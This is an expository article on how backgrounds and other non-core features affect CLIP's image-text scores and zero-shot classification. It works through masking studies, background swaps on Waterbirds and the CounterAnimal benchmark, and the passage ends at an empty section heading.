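# How background, colour and style affect CLIP's image-text scores and its zero-shot classification

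## How does CLIP classify an image, and what are core and non-core features?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that score how well a picture and a piece of text match. OpenAI released the first in 2021, and other groups have since trained many more with the same method on other data. CLIP is commonly used to classify images. Given a photograph and a list of candidate labels, a program picks the label whose text gets the highest score. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no example pictures, only the labels.

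CLIP's score depends on the whole image. Most photographs of polar bears also contain snow, and the score for "polar bear" depends on the snow as well as the bear. This does little harm and sometimes helps when the bear is in snow, but the prediction can be wrong when the bear is elsewhere, such as on grass in a zoo. Colour, texture and drawing style can mislead CLIP in the same way.

### Training on captions

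A CLIP model has two halves. An image encoder, f, turns a picture x into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, g, does the same for a text t. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built the image encoder either as a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, or as a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into small square patches. Their text encoder is a Transformer, the kind of network behind language models. A linear projection maps both outputs into one shared space, and normalisation rescales each to length 1. The results are the embeddings, and the match between picture and text is their inner product:

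A(x, t) = ⟨f(x), g(t)⟩

For vectors of length 1, this equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Dual Risk Minimization* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) calls it the affinity between x and t.

The training data were 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of N = 32,768. For each picture in a batch, the task is to find its own caption among all N. The loss for picture i is

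loss(i) = −log [ exp(A(x_i, t_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(A(x_i, t_j)/τ) ]

where j runs over the captions in the batch and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply differences in affinity count. The network learns τ along with everything else. A second loss swaps the roles, so that each caption has to find its picture, and the total is the average of the two. Training lowers this total by raising the affinity of the N true pairs and reducing that of the N² − N false ones, which at this batch size number over a billion.

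The loss does not refer to objects. If the snow in a photo of a polar bear helps to distinguish its caption from the 32,767 others in the batch, the image encoder can lower the loss by encoding the snow. The loss can fall further if the text encoder places the words "polar bear" close to snowy pictures.

SigLIP, a later model from Google DeepMind, replaces CLIP's comparison across the batch with a sigmoid loss that treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*). Classification with SigLIP typically still uses a softmax over the classes, according to *BiCLIP* (2026).

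### From prompts to a classifier

Classification reuses the same scores. The user writes one prompt t_y for each class y, usually by putting the class name into a template such as "a photo of a polar bear". A softmax then turns the affinities into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(A(x, t_y)/τ) / Σ_k exp(A(x, t_k)/τ)

where k runs over all the classes. The predicted class is the one with the highest affinity. The temperature affects how confident the prediction looks but not which class wins.

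In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) write the same calculation as a matrix product. They divide each prompt's embedding by τ, stack the results as the rows of a matrix W, and multiply W by the image embedding. This is a linear classifier whose weights come from text instead of labelled pictures, so changing the wording of the prompts changes the classifier. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by putting bare class names into the template "A photo of a {label}.", and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 templates. Bare names do worse partly because some are ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million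 training pictures.

The linear form also means that anything in the image embedding that lines up with a prompt's embedding adds to the score, whether it comes from the animal or the ground under it. Even small changes can matter because the softmax multiplies affinities by 1/τ, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. In an invented example, a model at that cap might give a polar bear on snow an affinity of 0.28 with "a photo of a polar bear" and 0.25 with "a photo of a brown bear". The margin, the gap between the two highest scores, is 0.03, and the softmax gives the polar bear a probability of 95%. If the bear is on grass instead, and the first affinity drops by 0.02 to 0.26 while the second rises by 0.02 to 0.27, the polar bear's probability falls to 27% and the prediction flips.

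### Core and non-core features

To say what has gone wrong in the second picture, one needs a way to separate the bear from its surroundings. Li and colleagues use a simple model of how labelled pictures come about:

X ← h_X(Xc, Xn, ε),  Y ← h_Y(Xc)

The arrows mean "is produced from". Xc stands for the core features, which define the class. For a polar bear, these are the long neck, the shape of the head and the build. Xn stands for the non-core features, such as snow, and ε for random noise. All three produce the picture X, but only the core features determine the label Y, so a polar bear on grass still has the label "polar bear".

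Snow and the label can still be correlated, and Li and colleagues' model includes two possible reasons. They may share a hidden cause, such as a photographer's trip to the Arctic, which yields pictures of polar bears in snow. Or there may be a direct link between Xc and Xn, since an animal whose body is suited to hunting seals on ice will mostly be found on ice. Li and colleagues assume that the mechanisms that produce pictures and labels stay the same across datasets, while the mix of core and non-core features may change.

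Two collections of pictures could each contain 100 polar bears and 100 brown bears. In the first, a set of wildlife photographs, 90 of the polar bears and 10 of the brown bears are on snow, so a bear on snow is a polar bear 90% of the time. The second combines summer pictures from a zoo with pictures of brown bears in winter. It has 10 polar bears and 40 brown bears on snow, so a bear on snow is a polar bear only 20% of the time. The rule for labelling a bear is the same in both collections, but a classifier that relies on snow does well on the first and badly on the second. A non-core feature whose link with the class breaks in this way is a spurious feature. Test data does include polar bears on grass, which *SwordBench* (2026) gives as an example of the uncommon backgrounds in CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs for testing CLIP.

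Li and colleagues consider non-core features useful when the core features are unclear. If a polar bear is barely visible in the distance, the snow around it is fair evidence, and a classifier that ignored the snow would make more mistakes on most image collections. Whether a feature is core also depends on the task. Dai and Joshi (2024) point out in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations* that a feature that is spurious for one task may be essential for another. For example, ice is non-core for "polar bear" but core for "glacier". An encoder that discarded backgrounds altogether would therefore be useless for many tasks.

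### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Overall accuracy can be high despite this kind of failure, because unusual combinations of class and non-core feature are rare. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore divided the data into groups, one for each combination, and reported the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

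Waterbirds is a well-known dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on their matching background, while in the test set each class is split evenly between land and water.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran zero-shot CLIP on it and reported the accuracy for each group in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*. The table shows their figures for ViT-L/14, a large Vision Transformer, trained here on the public LAION-2B collection. The group shares are calculated from the image counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024).

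| Group | Share of training set | Share of test set | Accuracy of zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 38.9% | 95.3% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 38.9% | 52.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 11.1% | 71.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 11.1% | 92.5% |
| Average with test-set shares | | | 75.6% |
| Average with training-set shares | | | 92.8% |

Both averages come from the same model's predictions. Weighting the groups by their shares of the training set, where landbirds on water are scarce, gives an average accuracy of 92.8%. But the classifier is right on only 52.5% of landbirds over water, barely better than guessing between two classes. The weights matter when comparing papers, since Sagawa and colleagues weight their average by the training-set shares and Peng and colleagues do not. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the weights.

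Worst-group accuracy mixes the effect of the background with any general preference for one class. Peng and colleagues also tested a larger model, ViT-H/14, which did worst on waterbirds on land, at 41.3%. But it got only 68.9% of waterbirds right even on water, so part of the failure is a tendency to answer "landbird" on any background. Comparing accuracy on the same class across backgrounds isolates the effect of the background better. Changing the background from water to land lowers ViT-H/14's accuracy on waterbirds by 27.6 points, and changing it from land to water lowers ViT-L/14's accuracy on landbirds by 42.8 points.

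Zero-shot CLIP never trains on Waterbirds, so the imbalanced training set cannot explain these errors. CLIP must have learned to associate water with waterbirds beforehand, whereas the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds could have learned the shortcut from the dataset. That model averaged 97.3% accuracy, with 60.0% on its worst group. The class names may strengthen CLIP's association. Dai and Joshi, for instance, used the prompts "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", which contain the words for the backgrounds.

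CelebA, another often-used dataset, contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, according to *SegDebias* (2025). The usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair, with gender as the non-core feature. Blond men are the rare group, making up 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures.

NICO++ (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of about 232,400 real photographs in 80 categories. Each category appears in 10 contexts shared by all categories, such as grass or water, and in 10 more of its own. The team searched the web for phrases such as "dog sitting on grass" and kept a picture only if two annotators agreed on it.

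### The original claim of robustness

In 2021, researchers had good reason to expect CLIP to do well on such tests. Networks trained on ImageNet were known to pick up patterns that hold only in ImageNet. Radford and colleagues reasoned that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit patterns specific to a dataset it has never trained on.

Zero-shot CLIP was tested on seven natural distribution shifts, which are collections of real images that share classes with ImageNet but come from other sources, including sketches, video frames and photos of household objects. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet makes five times as many mistakes on these as on ImageNet's own validation set. For models of this kind, accuracy on the shifted sets can be predicted from accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP did much better than this prediction, shrinking the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by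 up to 75%.

Radford and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on test sets with distribution shifts fell slightly. They asked whether the gain came from spurious correlations and said they could not answer confidently.

Later work supports a narrower version of this claim. Crabbé and colleagues confirm CLIP's advantage for shifts away from ImageNet, an advantage that earlier research had traced to its training data. They also cite a 2023 result in which no model, including CLIP, is significantly more robust than the others when the comparison uses both ImageNet and YFCC-15M, a set of captioned web photographs. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but much worse when a class name is ambiguous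 or the picture contains writing.

In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Radford and colleagues cautioned that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious correlations that its pre-training data share with the test data. For example, polar bears on snow are common both on the web and in ImageNet. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with almost no counterpart in the training data, CLIP scored 88%, below a simple logistic regression on raw pixels. They called it "a naive assumption" that a large and varied enough training set would leave nothing out of distribution. Their seven robustness tests could not show how much CLIP relies on shared correlations, because the paper reported accuracy by dataset and not by class and background.

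## How much do the scores change when the object or the background is removed?

Removing part of a photograph and recomputing the score is a direct way to find out what the score depends on. If the score for "a photo of a polar bear" stays the same when the bear is removed, the snow alone is enough to produce it. Li and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on 19,097 photographs. The results were nearly opposite for the two kinds of text prompt they used, the default prompt and a description of the object's appearance.

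### Photographs with strong context

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) collects photographs from 15 ImageNet classes. Eight have to do with sport: ski, snorkel, volleyball, hockey puck, swimming cap, baseball player, horizontal bar and balance beam. The others are howler monkey, dog sled, patio, miniskirt, sunglasses, seat belt and the space bar of a keyboard. Moayeri and colleagues chose these classes because of an earlier analysis of a ResNet-50, in which annotators looked at the five internal features that contributed most to each class's score and judged whether each feature picked out the object itself. The vast majority of features across ImageNet did, but for these 15 classes all five picked out something else.

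The scores may depend partly on the objects' usual surroundings. Howler monkeys usually appear in dense foliage, and a space bar appears alongside other, more noticeable keys. The objects also tend to be small and away from the centre of the picture.

Crowd workers traced the outline of each object, so either the object or the background can be blanked out. The outlines are good but not exact. On hidden check images, the overlap between a worker's outline and the reference outline averaged 0.76 of their combined area, so a small part of some objects probably remains after removal.

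### Describing a class without its surroundings

The default prompt for a balance beam was "An image of balance beam." The alternative was a short description of what the object looks like, called a concept description, which for the balance beam was "A long, thin piece of wood or metal elevated off the ground."

Li and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 write these descriptions. For animals, they asked for a short sentence on the visual features of the class, told GPT-4 to leave out its function, surroundings and usual environment, and gave a goldfish as an example. For "cougar", GPT-4 returned "a large, tawny cat with a muscular build and a small head". Earlier researchers had also used language models to write prompts, but with instructions such as "Describe an image from the internet of a(n) ...", which can lead the model to describe the surroundings. One sentence was too little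 for some classes, such as types of land use in satellite images, so Li and colleagues asked for six sentences for each of these and averaged their embeddings.

Descriptions for all 1,000 ImageNet classes cost less than 10 dollars, and the method is fairly repeatable. Li and colleagues generated three descriptions for each class in iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and computed the affinities of 20,000 pictures with each version. The standard deviation between versions averaged 0.0061, compared with a mean affinity of 0.2659.

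The descriptions can still be wrong, and Li and colleagues did not check every one. GPT-4 produced inaccurate descriptions of eye diseases and breast tissue. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, produced the wrong colour for the white-lipped peccary, and GPT-3.5's description of a bird included its "distinctive call", which a photograph cannot show.

Compared with a default prompt, a concept description adds the object's appearance and usually leaves out the class name. The name may tie the default prompt to the context, since captions containing "balance beam" mostly accompany pictures of gymnasts. The removal study compares only the two complete prompts, so it cannot separate the effect of adding the appearance from that of omitting the name.

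### What happened to the scores

The table gives the mean affinity between each picture and the prompt for its own class, with the change from the original picture in brackets.

| Prompt | Whole picture | Background removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.3473 | 0.2393 (−31.1%) | 0.3407 (−1.9%) |
| Concept description | 0.2660 | 0.2387 (−10.3%) | 0.1180 (−55.6%) |

With default prompts, removing the object hardly changes the score. The background alone scores 0.3407, much higher than the object alone, at 0.2393. With concept descriptions, the object alone scores higher, at about nine tenths of the original score, while the background alone scores less than half of the original.

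In some pictures, removing the object even raises the default score. One photograph of a balance beam had an affinity of 0.367 with its default prompt, which fell to 0.262 without the background but rose to 0.395 without the beam. Similarly, the score for a photograph of a horizontal bar rose from 0.333 to 0.367 when the bar was removed. With the descriptions, both pictures' scores fell more without the object than without the background. For the beam, the score went from 0.286 to 0.281 without the background and to 0.123 without the beam.

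The mean change for default prompts was −0.0066, but the score for a single picture can change by much more. The scores for the two examples rose by 0.028 and 0.034, so rises in some pictures must have cancelled falls in others. Li and colleagues report no spread, so the typical size of the change for a single picture is unknown.

Li and colleagues conclude that concept descriptions are reliable indicators of core features and that default prompts are more sensitive to non-core ones. They then used the descriptions in dual risk minimization, their method for fine-tuning CLIP. The results for these 15 classes support their conclusion, but the classes are an extreme sample. Moayeri and colleagues compared them with more ordinary objects, using models trained on ImageNet, and found that accuracy fell much further when an ordinary object was removed. Removing a common object would probably also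 lower CLIP's score for the default prompt by more than 1.9%.

### Why masked pictures can mislead

A photograph with a blank region looks unlike almost anything on the web, and the blank itself can change a model's output. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) measured this effect by removing small square patches from ImageNet pictures. Once a quarter of a picture was blacked out, a ResNet-50's predictions were largely unrelated to it. A researcher using a Vision Transformer can drop the unwanted patches instead, which leaves no black area. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends dropping patches for this reason.

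Li and colleagues do not state which CLIP model they used for the removal study or what they put in place of the removed pixels. These omissions matter most for the column without backgrounds. The objects are small, so removing the background blanks out most of the picture, and part of the 31.1% drop may come from the blank area rather than from the loss of the gymnasium or the snow.

Removing the object has the opposite risk, that some evidence of it remains. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) tested this on 1,000 pictures of birds. Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, still gave the right class for 13.3% of them after the bird was greyed out, and for 26.4% after it was blurred. Filling the hole with generated scenery removed much more of the evidence. The surroundings were the same in all versions, so the difference must come from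 what filled the hole. A grey patch, for instance, still shows the bird's outline.

Leftover outlines are unlikely to be the whole reason default scores barely fall. Moayeri and colleagues removed objects in three ways: greying out the object, greying out the entire box around it, and covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. Under each treatment, a small Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet still chose the missing object's class, out of 1,000, for more than half of the pictures. This was not a CLIP model, but the result shows that the context in these photographs can be enough to identify the class without any outline.

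Cropping is also a problem, because CLIP's standard preparation resizes a picture and keeps only the central square. Moayeri and colleagues found that the similar crop used for ImageNet often cuts off large parts of these objects, and sometimes the whole object. Masking the parts that are cut off does not change the image the model receives.

The contrast between the two prompts holds up best against these objections. Both prompts were scored on the same masked pictures, with the same blank areas and small objects. If the masks alone caused the changes, we would expect similar changes for both prompts, but the removal that changed the score more for one prompt changed it less for the other.

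The size of the contrast is less certain. Li and colleagues report elsewhere that a description's affinity is seldom very small for pictures that lack the core features of its class. This seems somewhat inconsistent with the low score of 0.1180 for pictures whose object has been masked. They give no average for ordinary pictures without the object, so the size of the mismatch is unclear. The masked region may have lowered the score more than a real absence would. Unmasked photographs of gymnasiums without a balance beam would be a useful comparison.

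A separate problem is that the percentages treat an affinity of 0 as "no match", although CLIP's training does not give 0 or any other value that meaning. *UniCLIP* (2022) points out that adding the same constant to every affinity leaves the contrastive loss unchanged, because the constant cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The loss rewards a true pair for scoring higher than the false pairs, whatever their absolute scores.

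In practice, the scores cover only part of the range from −1 to 1. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) never observed a negative score between a picture and a caption with CLIP's ViT-B/32, and scores generally ran from about 0 to 0.4. Even matching pairs score far below 1. According to *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026), the two encoders initially place pictures and texts in different narrow regions of the shared space, and training never fully closes the gap between them.

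If an affinity of 0.10 means "no match", the drop for default prompts without the background becomes 43.7% instead of 31.1%, and the drop for descriptions without the object becomes 89.2% instead of 55.6%. The other two drops grow to 2.7% for default prompts without the object and 16.4% for descriptions without the background, so the order of the four stays the same. The absolute differences don't change, which makes them safer to compare. Default prompts lose 0.108 without the background and 0.007 without the object, while descriptions lose 0.027 and 0.148.

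### From scores to predictions

Li and colleagues averaged only the score for the correct class. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its scores for different prompts, so we can't tell from these numbers whether CLIP would have classified a picture differently.

With two classes, the softmax simplifies to

p(first class) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A₁ − A₂)/τ))

where A₁ and A₂ are the two affinities. Only their difference appears in the formula. The table works through an invented example with τ = 0.01, the value at which OpenAI's CLIP models ended up after training.

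| Case | A₁ | A₂ | Average | A₁ − A₂ | Probability of first class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 88% |
| Both scores fall by 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 88% |
| Only the first falls by 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.275 | −0.01 | 27% |

If the scores for both classes fall by the same large amount, the prediction and its confidence don't change, but a fall less than a third as large flips the prediction if it affects only one class.

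The effect of the 0.108 drop for default prompts without the background therefore depends on how the scores for competing classes change. If they fell by the same amount, every prediction would stay the same. If a competitor's score didn't change, the odds of the correct class against it would shrink by a factor of exp(10.8), or about 49,000. Even the 0.0066 drop without the object would cut those odds almost in half if it affected only the correct class.

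A new wording of the description could well flip a close decision. Li and colleagues compare the standard deviation across repeated descriptions, 0.0061, with the mean score of 0.2659. It is small by that comparison, but by the same arithmetic as before, a shift of that size in one class's score changes the odds by a factor of 1.8.

A description's score can also depend strongly on its object being present and still be poor at telling classes apart. The description for the horizontal bar, "Long metal or wood bar held up by upright supports," could almost describe a balance beam. The scores for both classes' descriptions would probably drop a lot when either object is removed, but the gap between them on an intact picture may be small. Li and colleagues had a related problem when they put the description scores straight into the softmax. The scores for absent classes were too high and differed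 from class to class, which made the probabilities too evenly spread, so they had to rescale the scores for each class before using them in training.

It is useful, then, to split the two highest scores into two parts. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, do this with logits, which for CLIP are the affinities multiplied by 100. If ℓ₁ is the highest logit and ℓ₂ the next highest, then

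average: μ = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/2  margin: δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₂

The average μ reflects how well the picture matches the two leading prompts, and the margin δ reflects how much better it matches one than the other. Both scores can be recovered from them, since ℓ₁ = μ + δ/2 and ℓ₂ = μ − δ/2. In the example above, the first change lowers the average from 29 to 19 and leaves the margin at 2. A background that affected only the average would not harm classification.

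### Swapping the background behind the same bird

Sahoo and colleagues also ran an experiment that measures the effects of both the object and the background. They wanted to know why classifiers abstain (decline to answer when their confidence is low) more often for some groups than for others.

They took the birds from the Waterbirds test set and pasted each one onto four backgrounds, which made 23,176 composites. The bird, its position and its size stayed fixed. Replacing a lake with a forest changes the type of background, but it also changes the light, the colours and the clutter, and some of the effect on the score would occur with any new scene. So for comparison they also replaced backgrounds with others of the same type, such as one lake with another. Their measure is the ratio

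mean |change in margin when the type changes| / mean |change in margin when the type stays the same|

A ratio of 1 would mean that the type of background has no effect beyond that of an ordinary change of scene. Here the margin is the score of the class predicted before the swap minus the score of the other class, so it becomes negative if the swap changes the prediction.

| Encoder | Ratio for the margin | 95% interval |
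|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 1.67 | 1.63–1.72 |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32 | 1.56 | 1.52–1.60 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 1.39 | 1.35–1.43 |

The intervals come from resampling the original birds rather than the composites, because four pictures of the same bird are not independent. All three ratios are clearly above 1, but SigLIP's interval is not entirely above 1.5, the criterion Sahoo and colleagues used.

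The difference between land and water accounts for only part of the background's influence. For OpenAI's model, replacing a background with another of the same type changes the margin about 60% as much as switching between land and water does. For SigLIP, the figure is 72%.

For these measurements, Sahoo and colleagues used prompts that named 200 bird species, such as "a photo of a Black footed Albatross.", and then combined the scores of all species in a class into one. These prompts did not contain the word "waterbird", so that word cannot be the only link between the birds and the water. They also ran the experiment with the plain prompts "waterbird" and "landbird". The highest ratio across both sets of prompts, 1.93, comes from the plain prompts, which fits the suspicion that the words "water" and "land" strengthen the association.

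Changes in accuracy show the direction of the effect, which an average of absolute changes does not. Moving a bird from a mismatched background to its usual type of background raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons, and the reverse move lowered it in all 12. The comparisons covered three encoders, two sets of prompts and two classes of bird.

The ratios for the average of the two highest scores were only 1.04 to 1.09, so a change from land to water moved this average barely more than a change from one lake to another. The average and the margin each have their own control, so the ratios don't show which moved more. To compare the two directly, Sahoo and colleagues divided each one's change by its normal spread across the dataset. The margin still moved more in five of the six combinations of encoder and prompts, but the average moved slightly more for SigLIP with species prompts. SigLIP multiplies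 the cosine by 117.3 and adds a learned offset of −12.9, so its logits are zero at a cosine of 0.11. The offset shifts the average but cancels in the margin.

On Waterbirds, the background mostly affects the scores in the harmful way, by favouring one class over the other. In a random pair of birds, one on its usual background and one on a mismatched background, the bird on its usual background has the larger margin 69–75% of the time with species prompts, and still 67–72% of the time among correctly classified birds. The highest score alone distinguishes the two less well, at 58–61%.

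Every composite in this experiment has a complete scene behind the bird, which avoids the main weakness of the removal study. The composites are still artificial, with cut edges and lighting that may not match. Same-type swaps have these flaws too, so much of the flaws' effect should cancel in the ratio. Some may remain, for example if a bird cut out of a lake photograph looks more out of place in a forest than on another lake. Sahoo and colleagues caution that such artefacts and the variation between scenes limit causal conclusions.

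They also measured how much information about the context each part of the score carries in NICO++, which has 60 categories in six shared contexts, but they did not repeat the swaps on real photographs. In NICO++, the average carried slightly more information than the margin, although the difference was clear only for the LAION model. The design of the two datasets may explain this. In Waterbirds, water favours one of only two answers, whereas contexts such as grass or dim light in NICO++ occur with all 60 categories and may raise or lower many scores together.

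## How many errors does it cause when backgrounds change?

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, a dataset of labelled photographs of the same kinds of animal in different places. All the CLIP models they tested were less accurate on the less favourable backgrounds, by 7 to 30 percentage points. Later studies agree that accuracy drops, but they dispute how much of the drop comes from the background.

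### Building CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues took animal names from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and searched for each one on iNaturalist, a website where people share photographs of wildlife, collecting the latest 300 to 800 photographs. They discarded those with wrong labels, missing pixels or several kinds of animal, and those where the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the frame. Then they labelled the backgrounds by hand, using 14 categories such as water, snow, grass, sky and human (for example, a beetle on someone's hand).

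In the last step, Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the public LAION-400M collection, to classify every photograph among all 1,000 ImageNet classes with the prompt "A photo of <object label>." They kept an animal if the model's accuracy on it varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs on the background with the highest accuracy became the animal's easy group, and those on the background with the lowest accuracy became its hard group. The resulting dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

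The table gives the selecting model's accuracy on six of the classes.

| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow | 97.6% | grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | water | 93.6% | earth | 68.9% |
| Vulture | sky | 87.8% | tree | 41.8% |
| Flamingo | water | 79.7% | sky | 55.5% |
| Water snake | water | 68.9% | ground | 1.2% |
| Dung beetle | earth | 56.9% | hand | 17.0% |

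Averaged over the 45 classes, accuracy drops from 67.13% to 36.95% when the background changes. The drop is extreme for the water snake, perhaps because its name contains the easy background, as "waterbird" does. Accuracy also halves for vultures shown in a tree instead of the sky, even though the name "vulture" doesn't refer to the sky.

### Comparison with models trained on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues also tested 15 networks trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures. These networks' accuracy dropped by 7.7 to 20.3 points. With the ViT-B/32 design, for instance, the ImageNet-trained network lost 15.5 points and OpenAI's CLIP lost 23.5. CLIP's larger drop was surprising because it had done much better than ImageNet-trained networks on the distribution shifts that Radford and colleagues used in 2021.

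But the raw drops exaggerate the difference. The ImageNet networks learned from labelled examples of exactly these classes, so most of them are more accurate on the easy photographs. The ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet gets 79.8% of those right, compared with 69.1% for OpenAI's version. It is fairer to compare models that do about equally well on the easy group, as in these four pairs from Wang and colleagues' results.

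| ImageNet-trained model | Easy | Hard | CLIP model (training data) | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% | ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 81.8% | 68.2% | ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 82.2% | 66.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 88.3% | 80.0% | ViT-H/14 (DFN-5B) | 88.6% | 79.1% |

The ImageNet-trained model does better on the hard photographs in three of the four pairs, by 1 to 5 points, and slightly worse in the other. Wang and colleagues fitted a trend line to each family of models and also found an advantage for ImageNet training. The advantage seems real on these photographs, but modest.

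### The problem of letting CLIP choose the groups

Any model will look bad on the background where it did worst. Selecting that background favours those where accuracy was low by chance or because the photographs happened to be poor. Wang and colleagues deliberately biased their dataset towards CLIP's failures. They argue that earlier robustness tests were unsuitable for CLIP because researchers designed them around models trained on ImageNet.

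Their main defence is that the drop is not specific to the model used to choose the groups. They tested 27 other CLIP models, of different sizes and with different training data, and all did worse on the hard group, by 6.6 to 24.2 points. But the model used to choose the groups dropped the most, by 30.2 points. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 dropped 23.5 points and a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B dropped 24.2, so perhaps 6 or 7 of the 30 points come from the selection.

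The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues averaged OpenAI's 80 templates instead of using their single prompt, the selecting model's drop shrank to 23.5 points. They concluded that their procedure had overfitted mainly to the prompt rather than to the model. But the drops of the other ViT-B/32 models also shrank, by 3.4 to 5.5 points, so only part of the change is specific to the selecting model. They acknowledge overfitting to the model in a few classes. For example, a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data recognises fewer beavers on water, their "easy" background, than on grass (75.7% against 85.0%).

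In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the selecting model, and called the resulting dataset CounterAnimal-I. The table shows the drops from easy to hard, in percentage points.

| Model | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (selected CounterAnimal) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 23.5 | 19.8 |
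| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (selected CounterAnimal-I) | 15.4 | 27.7 |

Now the ImageNet-trained models lose more. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of training data contain different spurious features, and that their procedure can find either kind. This is plausible because the ranking reverses even for the two models that weren't used to select either dataset. But the reversal also means that we can't use CounterAnimal to determine which family is more robust in general. CLIP still loses about 20 points on groups selected using an ImageNet model, so its drop is not merely a result of using CLIP to select the groups.

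Wang and colleagues also checked how common the backgrounds are on the web. They searched LAION-5B, a larger public collection, for each animal and counted the backgrounds among the 100 closest matches. For polar bears, they found 17 pictures with snow and one with grass. The easy background was more common in 36 of the 44 classes they list, as one would expect if CLIP had learned the association from its training data. Frequency doesn't fully explain the errors, though. The selecting model almost never recognises water snakes on the ground, even though they appeared there 29 times, compared with 34 times in water.

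### Are the hard photographs harder for other reasons?

Photographs of the same kind of animal differ in more than their backgrounds. Flamingos in water are mostly standing, for instance, and those against the sky are usually flying. Some of the drop on CounterAnimal might therefore come from the pose, lighting or angle, though *SwordBench* and other papers treat the drop as evidence that CLIP relies partly on context.

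Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by removing the backgrounds. They split each photograph into segments with a separate model. For each segment, they greyed out the rest of the picture, cropped to the segment and enlarged it. CLIP then classified the segment that gave the true class its highest probability. If the background had caused the whole gap between the easy and hard groups, removing it should have closed the gap. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5.

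Using the true label to choose the segment is a kind of cheating, and Rubinstein and colleagues did it only to see what good masks could achieve. The label does not seem to explain the result. When they chose the segment using the predictions of five CLIP models instead, the gap was 8.8 points. In a check of 100 Waterbirds pictures, the label-based method chose something other than the bird in only five.

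Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the background is a factor but may not be the main reason why the hard photographs are harder. For some models, removing it left the gap almost unchanged, at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. This rough estimate of the background's effect could be too high or too low. Cropping also makes the animal larger, which could help with the hard photographs for reasons unrelated to the background. The grey area may also cause errors that hide part of the improvement.

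*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that mismatched backgrounds lower the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds from 88.3% to 70.1% for waterbirds and from 99.1% to 90.5% for landbirds. Pose and angle cannot explain these drops, because the same birds appear on both matching and mismatched backgrounds.

### Tracing each error to a part of the picture

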